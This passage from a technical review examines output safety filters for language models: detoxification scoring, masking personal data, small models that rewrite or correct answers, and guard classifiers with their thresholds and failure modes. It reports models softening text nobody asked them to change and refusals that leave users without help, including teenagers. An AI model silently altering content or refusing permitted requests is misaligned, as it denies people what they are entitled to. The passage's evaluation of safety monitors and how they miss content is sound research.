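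*J* = (1/*n*) Σ TOX × SIM × FL

where each factor runs from 0 to 1 and 1 is best. A score of 0.9 on all three gives only 0.73.

TOX comes from a classifier, but a text gets 0 if it is more toxic than the original and 1 if it is less toxic than the human version. SIM is a weighted average of the text's similarity to the original and to the human version. It compares the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. FL comes from a model built to judge translations. Dementieva and colleagues also tried general language models as judges of fluency, but the models' ratings correlated poorly with people's (below 0.35).

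Hallinan and colleagues point out a problem with any measure of meaning in this field. If the insult is part of what a sentence means, even a perfect rewrite loses some meaning, and a similarity score does not show whether the lost meaning was the insult or something the reader needed.

The human rewrites in the 2025 task show roughly how much a careful person changes. The organisers told annotators to rephrase wherever possible and to delete only as a last resort. A large language model then compared the 600 French rewrites with their originals and classified 10.8% as having the same content, 61.6% as slightly changed in tone, 24.3% as less emotionally intense, and 3.3% as missing some or all of the content.

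One of the organisers' baselines simply deletes listed words. Its lists range from 209 entries for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, to 3,390 for English and 141,000 for Russian. A filter that works from such lists may be much weaker in one language than in another, even with the same model behind it.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) describes an entry that closely follows the three steps of replacement. A word list guides the changes, a model trained for detoxification rewrites the sentence, and a classifier accepts or rejects the result. The entry came ninth, with an average *J* of 0.612. A simpler entry gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini an instruction and three examples in each language, with no further training. Its developers report an average of 0.768 on the nine languages that had training data and 0.718 on the six that did not. The classifier in the ninth-placed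 system tests for toxicity, and the system's gains on toxicity came with some loss of similarity, so adding a check helps only with the fault it is designed to detect.

In June 2026, *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* still described automatic detoxification as far below human level, especially in languages with little training data. Tatar had the lowest scores in the 2025 task. The paper attributes this to using one multilingual model for every language, and presents a system built for Tatar instead.

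### Masking personal data

Replacement works best for personal data, because a sentence usually still makes sense without the name. In the health service's patient draft, which repeats a name from a pasted letter, a small model such as those in the GLiNER Guard family can label each span as a person, address, telephone number or date of birth. The software then replaces each span with a placeholder. If the placeholders are numbered, so that [PERSON_1] is always the patient and [PERSON_2] is always her daughter, the reader can still follow who did what. The service can keep a private table matching names to placeholders and restore the names for readers entitled to see them.

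For masking, precision is the share of masked spans that were personal data, and recall is 1 minus the miss rate. Low precision damages the text. A model that treats every surname as a person will turn "Parkinson's disease" into "[PERSON]'s disease", which makes a medical summary useless.

Even a model with high recall can leak a name in many documents. If a model has a recall of 98%, a letter contains the patient's name ten times, and each miss is independent, the chance that the model masks all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one letter in five would still reveal the name. Real misses are not independent, because a model that misses an unusual name once tends to miss it repeatedly. Masking every copy of a name once the model has found it is a simple remedy for scattered misses, but it doesn't catch nicknames, misspellings, or names that the model never recognised.

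Nor does masking help with a description that fits only one person, such as the only midwife on a named island.

### Small models that choose the wrong word

Lexical simplification replaces a difficult word with an easier one, for example for readers with dyslexia or an intellectual disability. A replacing filter uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (Hayakawa, Bott and Saggion, 2025) examines the harm that a bad substitute does. It uses two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, because a model that runs on the reader's own device keeps their text private.

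The first method gave each model five examples in the prompt. The second was distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, supplied substitutes for 60,000 words per language, and the small models trained on the 30,000 for which Gemma's confidence was highest. Distillation raised most of the automatic scores. In English, the share of Llama's substitutes that matched a human suggestion rose from 27.8% to 54.4%, compared with 75.1% for Gemma.

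The human check was less encouraging. For 100 words in each of five languages, an annotator read the substitutes that no human had suggested and marked those that were ungrammatical, changed the meaning, were harder than the original, or made no sense. Hayakawa and colleagues count all of these as harmful. The table shows results for one model per language, as percentages of all words. The last column shows how many good substitutes remain if the system discards the lowest-confidence ones until only 10% of all words get a harmful substitute.

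| Language and model | Good, before → after distillation | Harmful, before → after | Good, with harm held to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama | 30 → 61 | 28 → 20 | 54 |
| Spanish, Llama | 9 → 56 | 12 → 21 | 50 |
| Catalan, Qwen | 34 → 38 | 52 → 49 | 34 |
| German, Qwen | 41 → 38 | 38 → 51 | 16 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 33 → 21 | 58 → 73 | 13 |

Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that distillation increases harmful substitutions, but across their ten pairs of model and language, harm rose in five, fell in four and stayed the same in one. In Spanish, Llama left 79% of the words alone before distillation, and 12 of its 21 changes were harmful. Afterwards it changed 77 words, and 21 of those changes were harmful. A smaller share of its changes did harm, but the number of harmful changes rose because it changed more words. The clearest warning comes from Japanese, where Qwen's automatic score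 rose slightly while its harmful substitutes went from 58% to 73%.

The system measures confidence by adding up the log probabilities the model gave to each piece of the substitute, and it keeps the original word if the sum falls below a cut-off. After distillation, this reduced Qwen's harmful substitutes in Spanish from 19% of words to 10%, and its good ones by only two percentage points. In German, holding harmful substitutes to the same 10% also removed more than half of Qwen's good ones, and in Japanese more than a third. Grammatical errors were especially hard to catch in these two languages. In Japanese, Llama's ungrammatical substitutes had an average score of −2.99, indicating more confidence than the −3.76 for substitutes that changed the meaning.

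These results rely on one annotator per language, and the cut-offs were fitted to the test examples, so a working system would probably do somewhat worse. The principle still suits a filter well, because a model that is unsure of its substitute can leave the word and flag the draft unless a policy absolutely requires the change.

The study also includes, perhaps unintentionally, an example of a technical term losing its precision. One test sentence describes two zoom lenses set to the same focal length, and the word to simplify is "focal". The human annotators most often suggested "main" and "central", so a system that wrote "main length" would get full marks even though the sentence would no longer mean anything in optics.

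### Softening that nobody requested

A service might instruct a general-purpose model to replace one word and keep the rest, but the model may also make changes that weren't requested. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested this with a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. They collected 23,347 sentences from the web that contained slurs, insults or other sensitive expressions. They told the model only to paraphrase each sentence and gave no instruction about tone. They asked for three paraphrases of each sentence, and the model refused only 232 times out of 70,041.

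Ten linguists then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, into four levels: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Of the taboo originals, 15.6% had a paraphrase that was still taboo, and 51.6% had one that was informal. Of the derogatory originals, 58.9% had a paraphrase in one of the two inoffensive levels. Paraphrases of taboo sentences were 1.7 levels milder on average.

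Some drop would appear even if the paraphrases changed nothing, because the labels are imperfect and a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But the same effect should push the polite sentences up, and they rose by only 0.16 of a step. So the softening is real, at least for this model, which is now old.

In one example, the original addresses someone with a homophobic slur and then asks a sensible question about the risk of HIV. Two of the paraphrases address him as "individual" instead, which a health service would probably welcome. The same kind of rewording would be a problem if it turned a patient's "the pain is bloody unbearable" into "the pain is considerable", because a doctor reads the first as urgent.

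A second small model would not reliably notice the change either. When Ferrara and colleagues had six open models of up to 14 billion parameters sort the same sentences without special training, the best agreed with the linguists 52% of the time. If a filter should have changed only one span, a word-by-word comparison of the two texts is a safer check. It will find every change outside that span, though it can't judge whether a change was good.

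### Where replacement fails

Replacing a word works only if the harm comes from that word. In the 2025 shared task it often didn't, even in texts that the organisers had collected for their rudeness. The annotator of the Japanese data considered 3,488 sentences and could rewrite only 600. Some of the others were harmless, but most were toxic throughout, with no other content to preserve. For French, a language model discarded about half of the most toxic sentences because it judged them impossible to detoxify.

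Replacing a term cannot fix the health service's draft instructions either, but for a different reason. A filter that replaced the name of a chemical with "the substance" would leave the quantities and the order of the steps in place. The replacement protects nobody if the user already knows which substance the draft is about. The MaRCo example of the complaint about black neighbours is worse in one respect, because the replacement hides the prejudice from a moderator who might have acted on it.

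Technical terms often have no synonym that can safely replace them. "Captopril" and "a blood-pressure drug" may be interchangeable in a newspaper, but a patient who asks whether her new tablets are safe to take with her old ones needs the name. A filter for a service that answers medical questions can keep a list of terms it must never alter, including drug names, doses and diagnoses, and flag the draft if one of them seems to break the policy.

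Replacing a word inside a quotation with a synonym, even a good one, makes the quotation false. If the filter swaps the slur in the history draft for "patient", the answer misquotes a doctor of the time, and a reader could conclude that he spoke respectfully of the people in his care. Asterisks or a bracketed note would spare the reader the slur and keep the record honest because, unlike a synonym, they show that the word was changed.

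The lack of notice also matters outside quotations. Researchers in this field mostly intended software to suggest a milder wording, which the writer could accept or reject. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of synthetic training data for detoxification, states that its purpose is not to "force automatic changes to content". An output filter does force such changes, and the reader, who never sees the first version, takes the altered one for the main model's answer.

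A silent change can also confuse the rest of the conversation. If the service stores the main model's original draft in the conversation history and the reader asks about a word the filter inserted, the main model will have to answer a question about a word that isn't in the stored text. Storing the edited version avoids this, and a notice that a term has been changed adds only one line.

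## Rewriting a whole answer with a smaller model

A filter model has to write a new answer when replacing a single word wouldn't fix the draft. In the case of the health service's instructions draft, a better answer would leave out the prohibited steps and cover something else, such as how to store the chemicals and what to do after exposure. A refusal may also need rewriting. If a fifteen-year-old asks how to stop feeling worthless and the main model replies that it can't help with that, changing a word of the refusal gives her no support.

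Rewriting a whole answer is harder for a smaller model than replacing a term or scoring a text. The reader sees the smaller model's sentences instead of the more capable model's, along with any mistakes it introduces.

### Combining several drafts

*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small model can improve a much larger one's text, though on tasks unrelated to safety. The small model, LMCor, has 250 million parameters. In most of the experiments, it corrected text from the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

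PaLM first writes five candidate texts, four by choosing words with some randomness and one by taking the most likely word piece at each step. LMCor then reads the task and the candidates together and writes the final text, without a separate ranking step. Vernikos and colleagues trained it on tasks with known good answers, from which it learned to favour some candidates, combine parts of several and make its own edits. In one illustration, it rewrites the first candidate using "American" from the second and "the Nobel" from the third.

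| Task and measure | PaLM alone | Small model without PaLM's candidates | LMCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Describing a restaurant from a list of facts (ROUGE-L) | 45.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Summarising an article in one sentence (ROUGE-L) | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.7 |

F0.5 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares, in order, with a reference text. Performance also improved on a fourth task, English-to-German translation, but the main model there had only 2.9 billion parameters.

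The middle column matters most for a filter. On the restaurant descriptions, the small model did nearly as well without PaLM's candidates, so most of LMCor's lead over PaLM came from training on the task. On summaries, the small model did slightly better without the candidates, which Vernikos and colleagues attribute to their poor quality. The grammar and translation tasks give clearer evidence that two models together can do better than either alone.

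Training the grammar corrector also took a lot of data, about 60,000 examples. When trained on 1,000, it did worse than PaLM alone, and it needed about 10,000 to match PaLM. A service that rewrites unsafe answers would need a similar collection of drafts and good corrections.

### Learning from corrected answers

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) built such a collection in *Aligner*. They gathered 27,000 questions and had open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2, write about 57,000 answers. GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and human annotators then corrected the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The human annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections. They first wrote a harmless answer, then a helpful correction that took both the original and the harmless answer into account. Answers that already met the principles stayed as they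 were.

Each training example therefore consists of a question *x*, an original answer *y*ₒ and a corrected answer *y*꜀. The corrector, called Aligner, reads the first two and learns to write the third. Training minimises

loss(*φ*) = −E[ log *μ*_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) ]

where *μ*_φ is the probability that a corrector with parameters *φ* assigns to the corrected answer, and E is the average over the training examples.

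This loss covers the corrector alone, whereas readers see the output of the whole system. Ji and colleagues connect the two as follows. The system could reach the corrected answer from any draft *y*ₖ that the main model might write. With *π* for the main model's probabilities and *π*′ for the whole system's,

*π*′(*y*꜀ | *x*) = Σₖ *μ*_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₖ, *x*) *π*(*y*ₖ | *x*) ≥ *μ*_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) *π*(*y*ₒ | *x*)

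The inequality holds because the right-hand side is one term of the sum and no term is negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

−log *π*′(*y*꜀ | *x*) ≤ −log *μ*_φ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*) − log *π*(*y*ₒ | *x*)

The last term doesn't depend on *φ*, so training the corrector lowers an upper bound on the whole system's loss without access to the main model's parameters or probabilities. The bound is loose because any particular long draft is very improbable. The derivation explains why the training objective makes sense, but only experiments can show how good the rewritten answers are.

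A corrector trained only on flawed answers might learn to change everything. Ji and colleagues therefore first train the model to copy, using part of the training data with each original answer as its own target, and then train it on corrections. They tried this warm-up on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and found that it improved the final result, though the best share was hard to determine. The trained corrector can copy a draft, edit part of it or replace it. They also found a direction in its internal activations that roughly controls how much it changes the draft. Adding more of this direction moved the output further from the draft, and subtracting it brought the output closer to a copy.

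### What Aligner's percentages measure

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 main models without further training. The 7-billion corrector is smaller than only some of these models, since four of them also have 7 billion parameters. In the best-known result, it improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 17.5% and harmlessness by 26.9%.

These percentages are net win rates. GPT-4 compared each original answer with its corrected version and gave reasons, and crowdworkers checked its verdicts. The score is

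*ω* = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

where a win means that the judges preferred the corrected version. Suppose that the corrector rewrites 200 answers, of which 95 win, 60 lose and 45 draw. The score is 35/200, or 17.5%. With 35 wins, no losses and 165 draws it would also be 17.5%, although no answer would have got worse. A net gain therefore does not show how many good answers the corrector spoiled.

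GPT-4 scored corrections of its own answers, made by a corrector that had partly learned from GPT-4, which could easily distort the result. As a check, Ji and colleagues ran a double-blind human evaluation of the 2-billion-parameter corrector. The human scores were within four percentage points of GPT-4's on all four main models they tested, so the gains are unlikely to come only from bias in GPT-4's scoring.

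The average over all 11 models is more confusing. For the 7-billion corrector, the abstract and conclusion of the final version give a helpfulness gain of 68.9%, while its results section gives 21.9%. Both figures can be reproduced from the same table of results. The 68.9% matches the average of two tests, on replies to emotional messages and on summaries of dialogues. The 21.9% matches the average for helpfulness on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of mostly harmful questions. GPT-4's 17.5% also comes from those two sets, so it belongs with the 21.9%. (The average harmlessness gain is 22.8% in the abstract, but the table works out at 23.8%.)

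For GPT-4, the corrector's size affected the two scores in opposite ways. The first two columns of figures are averages over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Corrector's parameters | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +10.3% | +28.9% | −0.5% |
| 7 billion | +17.5% | +26.9% | −1.2% |
| 13 billion | +29.5% | +22.6% | −0.2% |

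The smallest corrector made GPT-4's answers safer, but a larger one was needed to make them more helpful. This pattern is not a reliable rule, because it does not hold on average across the 11 models. All three correctors also slightly lowered GPT-4's truthfulness score (last column), which casts some doubt on Ji and colleagues' claim that the corrector adds no false content.

Most questions in BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are harmful, so GPT-4 often refused them, and a corrector can make a bare refusal more helpful just by adding an explanation. Consistent with this, GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 80 to 128 units (apparently words or tokens) after correction, and those of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, grew from 26 to 90. Claude 2 also had the largest helpfulness gains on these questions with the 7-billion-parameter corrector, 58.4% and 69.4%. Improving a one-line refusal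 helps the reader, but it doesn't show how correction affects a long, accurate answer.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner needs the complete draft before it can start, and then it writes a complete answer. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time instead. The main model writes a sentence, and the corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, then copies or rewrites the new sentence. The main model continues from the corrected text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

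With *q* for the question, *p* for the answer so far, *y*¹ for the new sentence and *y*² for its correction, training minimises

loss = −E[ log *A*(*y*² | *y*¹, *q* + *p*) ]

where *A* is the probability that the corrector assigns to the corrected sentence. This is Aligner's loss with the answer so far added to the input.

Correcting each sentence before the main model writes the next, instead of correcting the whole answer as Aligner does, means that most of the content can still come from the main model. The main model builds on each correction, so a small early change can redirect the whole answer, and the corrector needs less knowledge of its own. Lou and colleagues tested this on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. A corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by about 3.5%, and one as large as the main model raised it by 3.6%. A corrector with 2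 billion parameters working sentence by sentence achieved about the same gain as one with 70 billion correcting whole answers.

To improve safety, Lou and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter corrector on the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with GPT-4 as judge. The largest gains they report over the unaided model are 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, but a service that fixed the number of correction rounds in advance might gain less. They also give a maximum of 76.1% for helpfulness, without reconciling it with the 41.2%. Harmlessness kept rising with more correction rounds, but helpfulness eventually began to fall, which they attribute to wordiness.

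Correcting an answer while the main model is still writing it has drawbacks that rewriting the whole answer avoids. The main model has to continue from an altered beginning, and an operator who rents the model can arrange this only if the interface allows it. A mistake by the corrector can also spread. If it wrongly changes a dose in the second sentence, the main model may use that dose to calculate a week's supply in the third.

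### Replacing a refusal

In *SLM as Guardian*, Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2024) used a small model to detect harmful requests and write the replies itself. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024), the model was trained on both tasks together, and its replies explain the safety concern. Kwon and colleagues report that it matched or surpassed publicly available large language models at both tasks.

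In this design, the small model responds to the request rather than to a draft answer, so it can't lose any of a draft's content. The reply to a harmful request is also fairly easy to write, since it needs courtesy and a reason more than expert knowledge. But if the small model mistakenly flags a harmless medical question, the user gets no expert answer.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CR4T* (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers) that a refusal can itself harm a teenager who is looking for help, so their system rewrites refusals as well as unsafe answers. A small classifier first assigns the request to one of five areas: sexual content and boundaries, abuse, self-harm, risky or illegal behaviour, and drugs. It assigns about 85% of requests correctly. The main model then writes a draft, which the system rewrites if detectors find unsafe content or a refusal. Each area has its own rules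 on what to remove and add. For self-harm, for example, the rewrite must drop any detail about methods, acknowledge the person's distress and encourage them to seek support.

An and colleagues gave 513 prompts, mostly from two collections of child-safety tests, to four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They compared rewriting all 2,052 answers with rewriting only the 262 that were unsafe or refusals.

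| Treatment | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 (1.22%) | 239 (11.65%) |
| Every answer rewritten | 15 (0.73%) | 187 (9.11%) |
| Only unsafe or refusing answers rewritten | 8 (0.39%) | 77 (3.75%) |

(The first row adds up to 264, apparently because two answers counted as both.) Selective rewriting turned 177 of the 262 answers (67.6%) into answers that were neither unsafe nor refusals. The rate ranged from 96% for Qwen 2.5 to 34% for Llama 3.1.

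Rewriting everything did worse because it also created faults in good answers. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it raised refusals from 2 to 31 and unsafe answers from 4 to 6. Llama 3.1's refusals rose from 89 to 127.

CR4T is good evidence for rewriting selectively, but much weaker evidence about small rewriters. An and colleagues do not name a separate rewriting model, and the large differences between the four main models would make sense if each one rewrote its own answers. The test also used benchmark prompts rather than conversations with real teenagers, and An and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard, which labelled answers as safe or unsafe, was not designed to assess risks to adolescents.

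### Lost detail and added errors

The main objection to all of these systems except SLM as Guardian is that the weaker model may remove something correct or add something false. Suppose the health service's main model writes, "Take captopril an hour before meals, and don't take potassium supplements with it unless your doctor agrees." The weaker model might cautiously rewrite this as, "Take your medicine as prescribed and talk to your doctor about any concerns," which omits the warning about potassium.

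Ji and colleagues' own examples include losses of this kind. In one, a user proudly reports building a shelf from odd parts. Llama 2 70B's answer congratulates the user and offers help with any concerns about stability or durability. The 13-billion Aligner's correction drops that offer, adds an assurance that the shelf will be sturdy, and ends with a long, barely grammatical sentence about supporting people in their goals. The correction appears in a group of examples about emotional messages and may well be warmer, but it reassures the user even though nobody has inspected the shelf.

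In another example, a user asks GPT-4 for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggests a mild phrase and adds that respect is better. The 7-billion-parameter Aligner keeps the advice about respect and deletes the phrase, which was the only part that answered the question. An operator with a strict policy might want that, but under a looser policy the rewrite has removed permitted content.

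Selected examples can't show how often this happens, and the averages are mixed. Llama 2's three chat models wrote the longest drafts, and correction shortened their answers by about a quarter. Some of what was cut was probably padding. But with the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the largest model's answers showed little or no overall gain in helpfulness, improving by 5.2% on BeaverTails and worsening by 6.6% on HarmfulQA.

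The results on factual tasks are more reassuring. When Ji and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter corrector on GPT-4's answers, scores rose by 1.89% on programming problems, 0.72% on exam questions and 0.11% on mathematics. A corrector that regularly damaged correct answers would have lowered the scores. Ji and colleagues think it often copies the answer when a question is unlike its training data, which is the right behaviour for a weaker model. But the tests measure only net changes in final answers, so they wouldn't detect a lost warning or qualification.

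Comparing Aligner with GPT-4 revising its own answers gives a better idea of what is lost by using a weaker writer. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its drafts, helpfulness rose by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, helpfulness rose by 17.5% and harmlessness by 26.9%. Ji and colleagues present Aligner as the better method on both measures, but for GPT-4 it was better only on harmlessness.

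CR4T's quality ratings don't settle the question either. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 rated the answers' informational value at an average of 3.54 out of 5 before rewriting and 3.93 after, but about nine in ten of the rewritten answers had been refusals, which had little information to lose. An and colleagues also found no significant loss of information among the 1,790 answers that were safe from the start, which was to be expected because the system passes such answers through unchanged.

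Researchers could test a rewriter directly by listing the facts, warnings and conditions in each draft, then counting how many survive in the rewrite and how many unsupported claims it adds. Net preferences, overlap with a reference text and tone ratings each miss some of these changes. Until a particular rewriter has been tested this way, the safest course is to limit how many good drafts it rewrites. In the earlier example of 100,000 drafts, 99,000 are harmless and the filter flags 990 of those by mistake. If a rewriter spoiled 2% of the good drafts it handled, rewriting everything would spoil 1,980 good drafts, while rewriting only flagged drafts would spoil about 20.

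The main models in these experiments range from PaLM and GPT-4 to small open models such as GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025. They are also well behind the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5. The results for refusals may still apply to stronger main models, whose refusals can be just as short and unhelpful. The results for detailed answers are less likely to apply, because a stronger model's draft contains more correct detail that a rewriter of 2 or 7 billion parameters could not have supplied and may not recognise as important.

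## How a small model decides to flag a text

A service that withholds or rewrites only flagged drafts needs accurate flags. A guard model usually gives each draft a score between 0 and 1, and the service compares the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the draft.

### One verdict, step by step

The software first puts the policy and the exchange into a template, a fixed text with gaps. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives the template for IBM's guard. The template begins with an instruction to the model to act as a safety agent and judge either the user's message or the assistant's. The request and the answer come next, followed by the definition of one risk. The template ends with the question of whether the message is harmful under that definition and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No".

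Like any language model, the guard then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 likeliest tokens and add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes" and of those that contain "no", ignoring capitals and spaces. With *P*(unsafe) and *P*(safe) for the two sums,

score = *P*(unsafe) / [*P*(unsafe) + *P*(safe)]

Suppose that the guard reads the health service's history draft, which quotes a slur. It gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. The sums are 0.48 and 0.32, so the score is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. (Taken literally, the matching rule would also count "know" as a "no", but a model trained to answer yes or no gives such words very little probability.)

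The usual threshold is 0.5, so the software flags the draft. If the policy allows quotation, this is a false alarm.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the instructions draft, which the policy prohibits, scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags both drafts, and with a threshold of 0.7 it lets both through. No threshold can pass the history draft and flag the instructions draft, because the guard gave the history draft the higher score.

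The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks texts, whatever the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Padhi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.871 for their 8-billion-parameter model in December 2024, so the model ranked about one in eight such pairs in the wrong order.

For a given ranking, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The middle row of this table repeats the earlier example of 100,000 drafts, 1,000 of them prohibited. The other two rows are invented to go with it.

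| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 960 | 40 | 3,960 | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 99 | 87.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 60 more prohibited drafts at the price of 2,970 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. If the score *s* really is the probability that a draft is prohibited, passing the draft has an expected cost of *s* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *s* times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

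*s* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/11, or about 0.09.

A guard's score can rarely be read as the probability that a text is harmful. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities on a test set where half the texts are harmful. A score of 0.60 then means odds of 3 to 2 that the text is harmful. If only 1% of texts in real traffic are harmful, and harmful and harmless texts otherwise look the same as in the test set, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 and the same score means a probability of about 1.5%. It is safer to choose the threshold using a labelled sample of the service's own traffic.

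An operator can also use a second cut-off for doubtful cases. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier for Bangla that refuses a request if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request for review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less. A request with 0.38 for "unsafe" and 0.50 for its most likely label would go to review. The developers also keep a stricter setting with a refusal threshold of 0.35, which would refuse the same request.

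### Guards that write their verdict

Llama Guard 3 writes its verdict as text. *Llama Guard* documents software that returns no score and treats an answer as unsafe if the word "unsafe" appears in the output, so an operator who uses the model this way has no threshold to adjust. The model still computes probabilities, however, and Padhi and colleagues adapted Llama Guard and similar guards to derive scores from those probabilities.

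A score covers only the kinds of harm named in the template. Padhi and colleagues prompted Google's ShieldGemma to check only for "dangerous content", then tested it on texts that included hate speech and sexual material. The 9-billion-parameter version caught 26% of the harmful texts, and it may have missed some of the others because the prompt was so narrow. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on monitoring dialogue, runs the same model under four guidelines, for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information, and uses the highest score.

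Each extra question is another chance for a false alarm. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies the rules of the social network Bluesky by asking Shieldstral 1.0, a guard with 3 billion parameters, ten questions about each post. A post passes only if all ten scores are below 0.5. Otherwise, it gets the label with the highest score. If each question had a 1% false-alarm rate and the mistakes were independent, the guard would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless posts.

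### Policies supplied at run time

Shieldstral is trained to take the operator's policy as input with each text it checks. Llama Guard 4 learned its own policy in training, but the Bluesky experiment replaced that policy through the prompt. A health service could add a rule against giving children's doses in the same way.

The newer guards differ in how they report a breach. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks a request, an answer or both, with or without images, and lists the supplied rules that the content breaks. DynaGuard gives a single pass-or-fail verdict.

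A guard model can be given a new policy and still not follow it. *AdaGuard* (September 2026), a paper on user-defined policies, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen reads the policy as context but still uses its fixed safety categories. Such a model may have no category for harmless content that the policy bans, such as any mention of a competitor's products.

Testers can check whether a guard follows its policy by keeping the content the same and changing the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images and finds that existing guards often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow the changed policy. A test with one fixed policy would not reveal this problem, because a guard that ignores the policy and relies on its general idea of harm can still score well.

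### GLiGuard

A guard model only has to choose between a few labels, so it doesn't need to write out its verdict. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) use an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers but doesn't write. Their company, Fastino Labs, released the roughly 300-million-parameter model in May 2026.

GLiGuard's input begins with the names of the tasks and their possible labels, with a marker before each label. The text to check comes next. Every token in the input can influence every other, so the numbers the encoder computes at a label's marker depend on both the label and the text. A small network turns these numbers into one raw score per label. In a single pass, GLiGuard can judge the request and the answer, detect a refusal, and check for 14 categories of harm and 11 techniques for tricking a model.

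For a choice between two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the software applies softmax to the raw scores, so the probabilities add up to 1. Harm categories don't exclude one another, so each raw score *s* gets its own probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

A draft with raw scores of 1.2 for privacy and 0.5 for hate gets probabilities of 0.77 and 0.62. Both probabilities exceed the threshold of 0.5, so GLiGuard reports both categories.

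GLiGuard's final verdict is "unsafe" if either the safety label or any harm category indicates a problem. Like a lower threshold, this rule catches more harmful texts and raises more false alarms. For answers, the rule raised F1 from 88.9 to 91.0 on HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful cases, and lowered it slightly on the other three tests, leaving the average at 82.7. A detected refusal changes the verdict to "safe", so GLiGuard can cancel a correct flag if it misclassifies a harmful answer as a refusal.

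The table gives average F1 on four tests of answers and five of requests. The last two columns show how long one verdict takes on an A100, a data-centre chip. Zaratiana and colleagues measured this time for only some of the guards.

| Guard | Parameters | Answers | Requests | Short text (64 tokens) | Long text (1,024 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 82.7 | 87.7 | 26 ms | 73 ms |
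| WildGuard | 7 billion | 82.4 | 88.0 | – | – |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 69.3 | 89.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 84.1 | 88.7 | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 75.9 | 84.6 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 70.8 | 82.5 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 66.5 | 69.6 | 85 ms | 314 ms |

GLiGuard's second place on answers depends heavily on one test, SafeRLHF, where it scored 84.5 and no other guard scored above 70.5. It averaged 82.1 on the other three tests, compared with 88.6 for Qwen3Guard. It did worst on XSTest, which checks for overreaction to harmless requests, scoring 74.3 against WildGuard's 94.7.

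The SafeRLHF comparison may not be fair. WildGuard's scores on all four answer tests are identical to those Na quotes from an earlier paper, where F1 covers only the harmful class. Zaratiana and colleagues say they report macro-averaged F1, which usually averages over both classes. If they took WildGuard's scores from the literature and calculated GLiGuard's differently, the two models' scores are not comparable.

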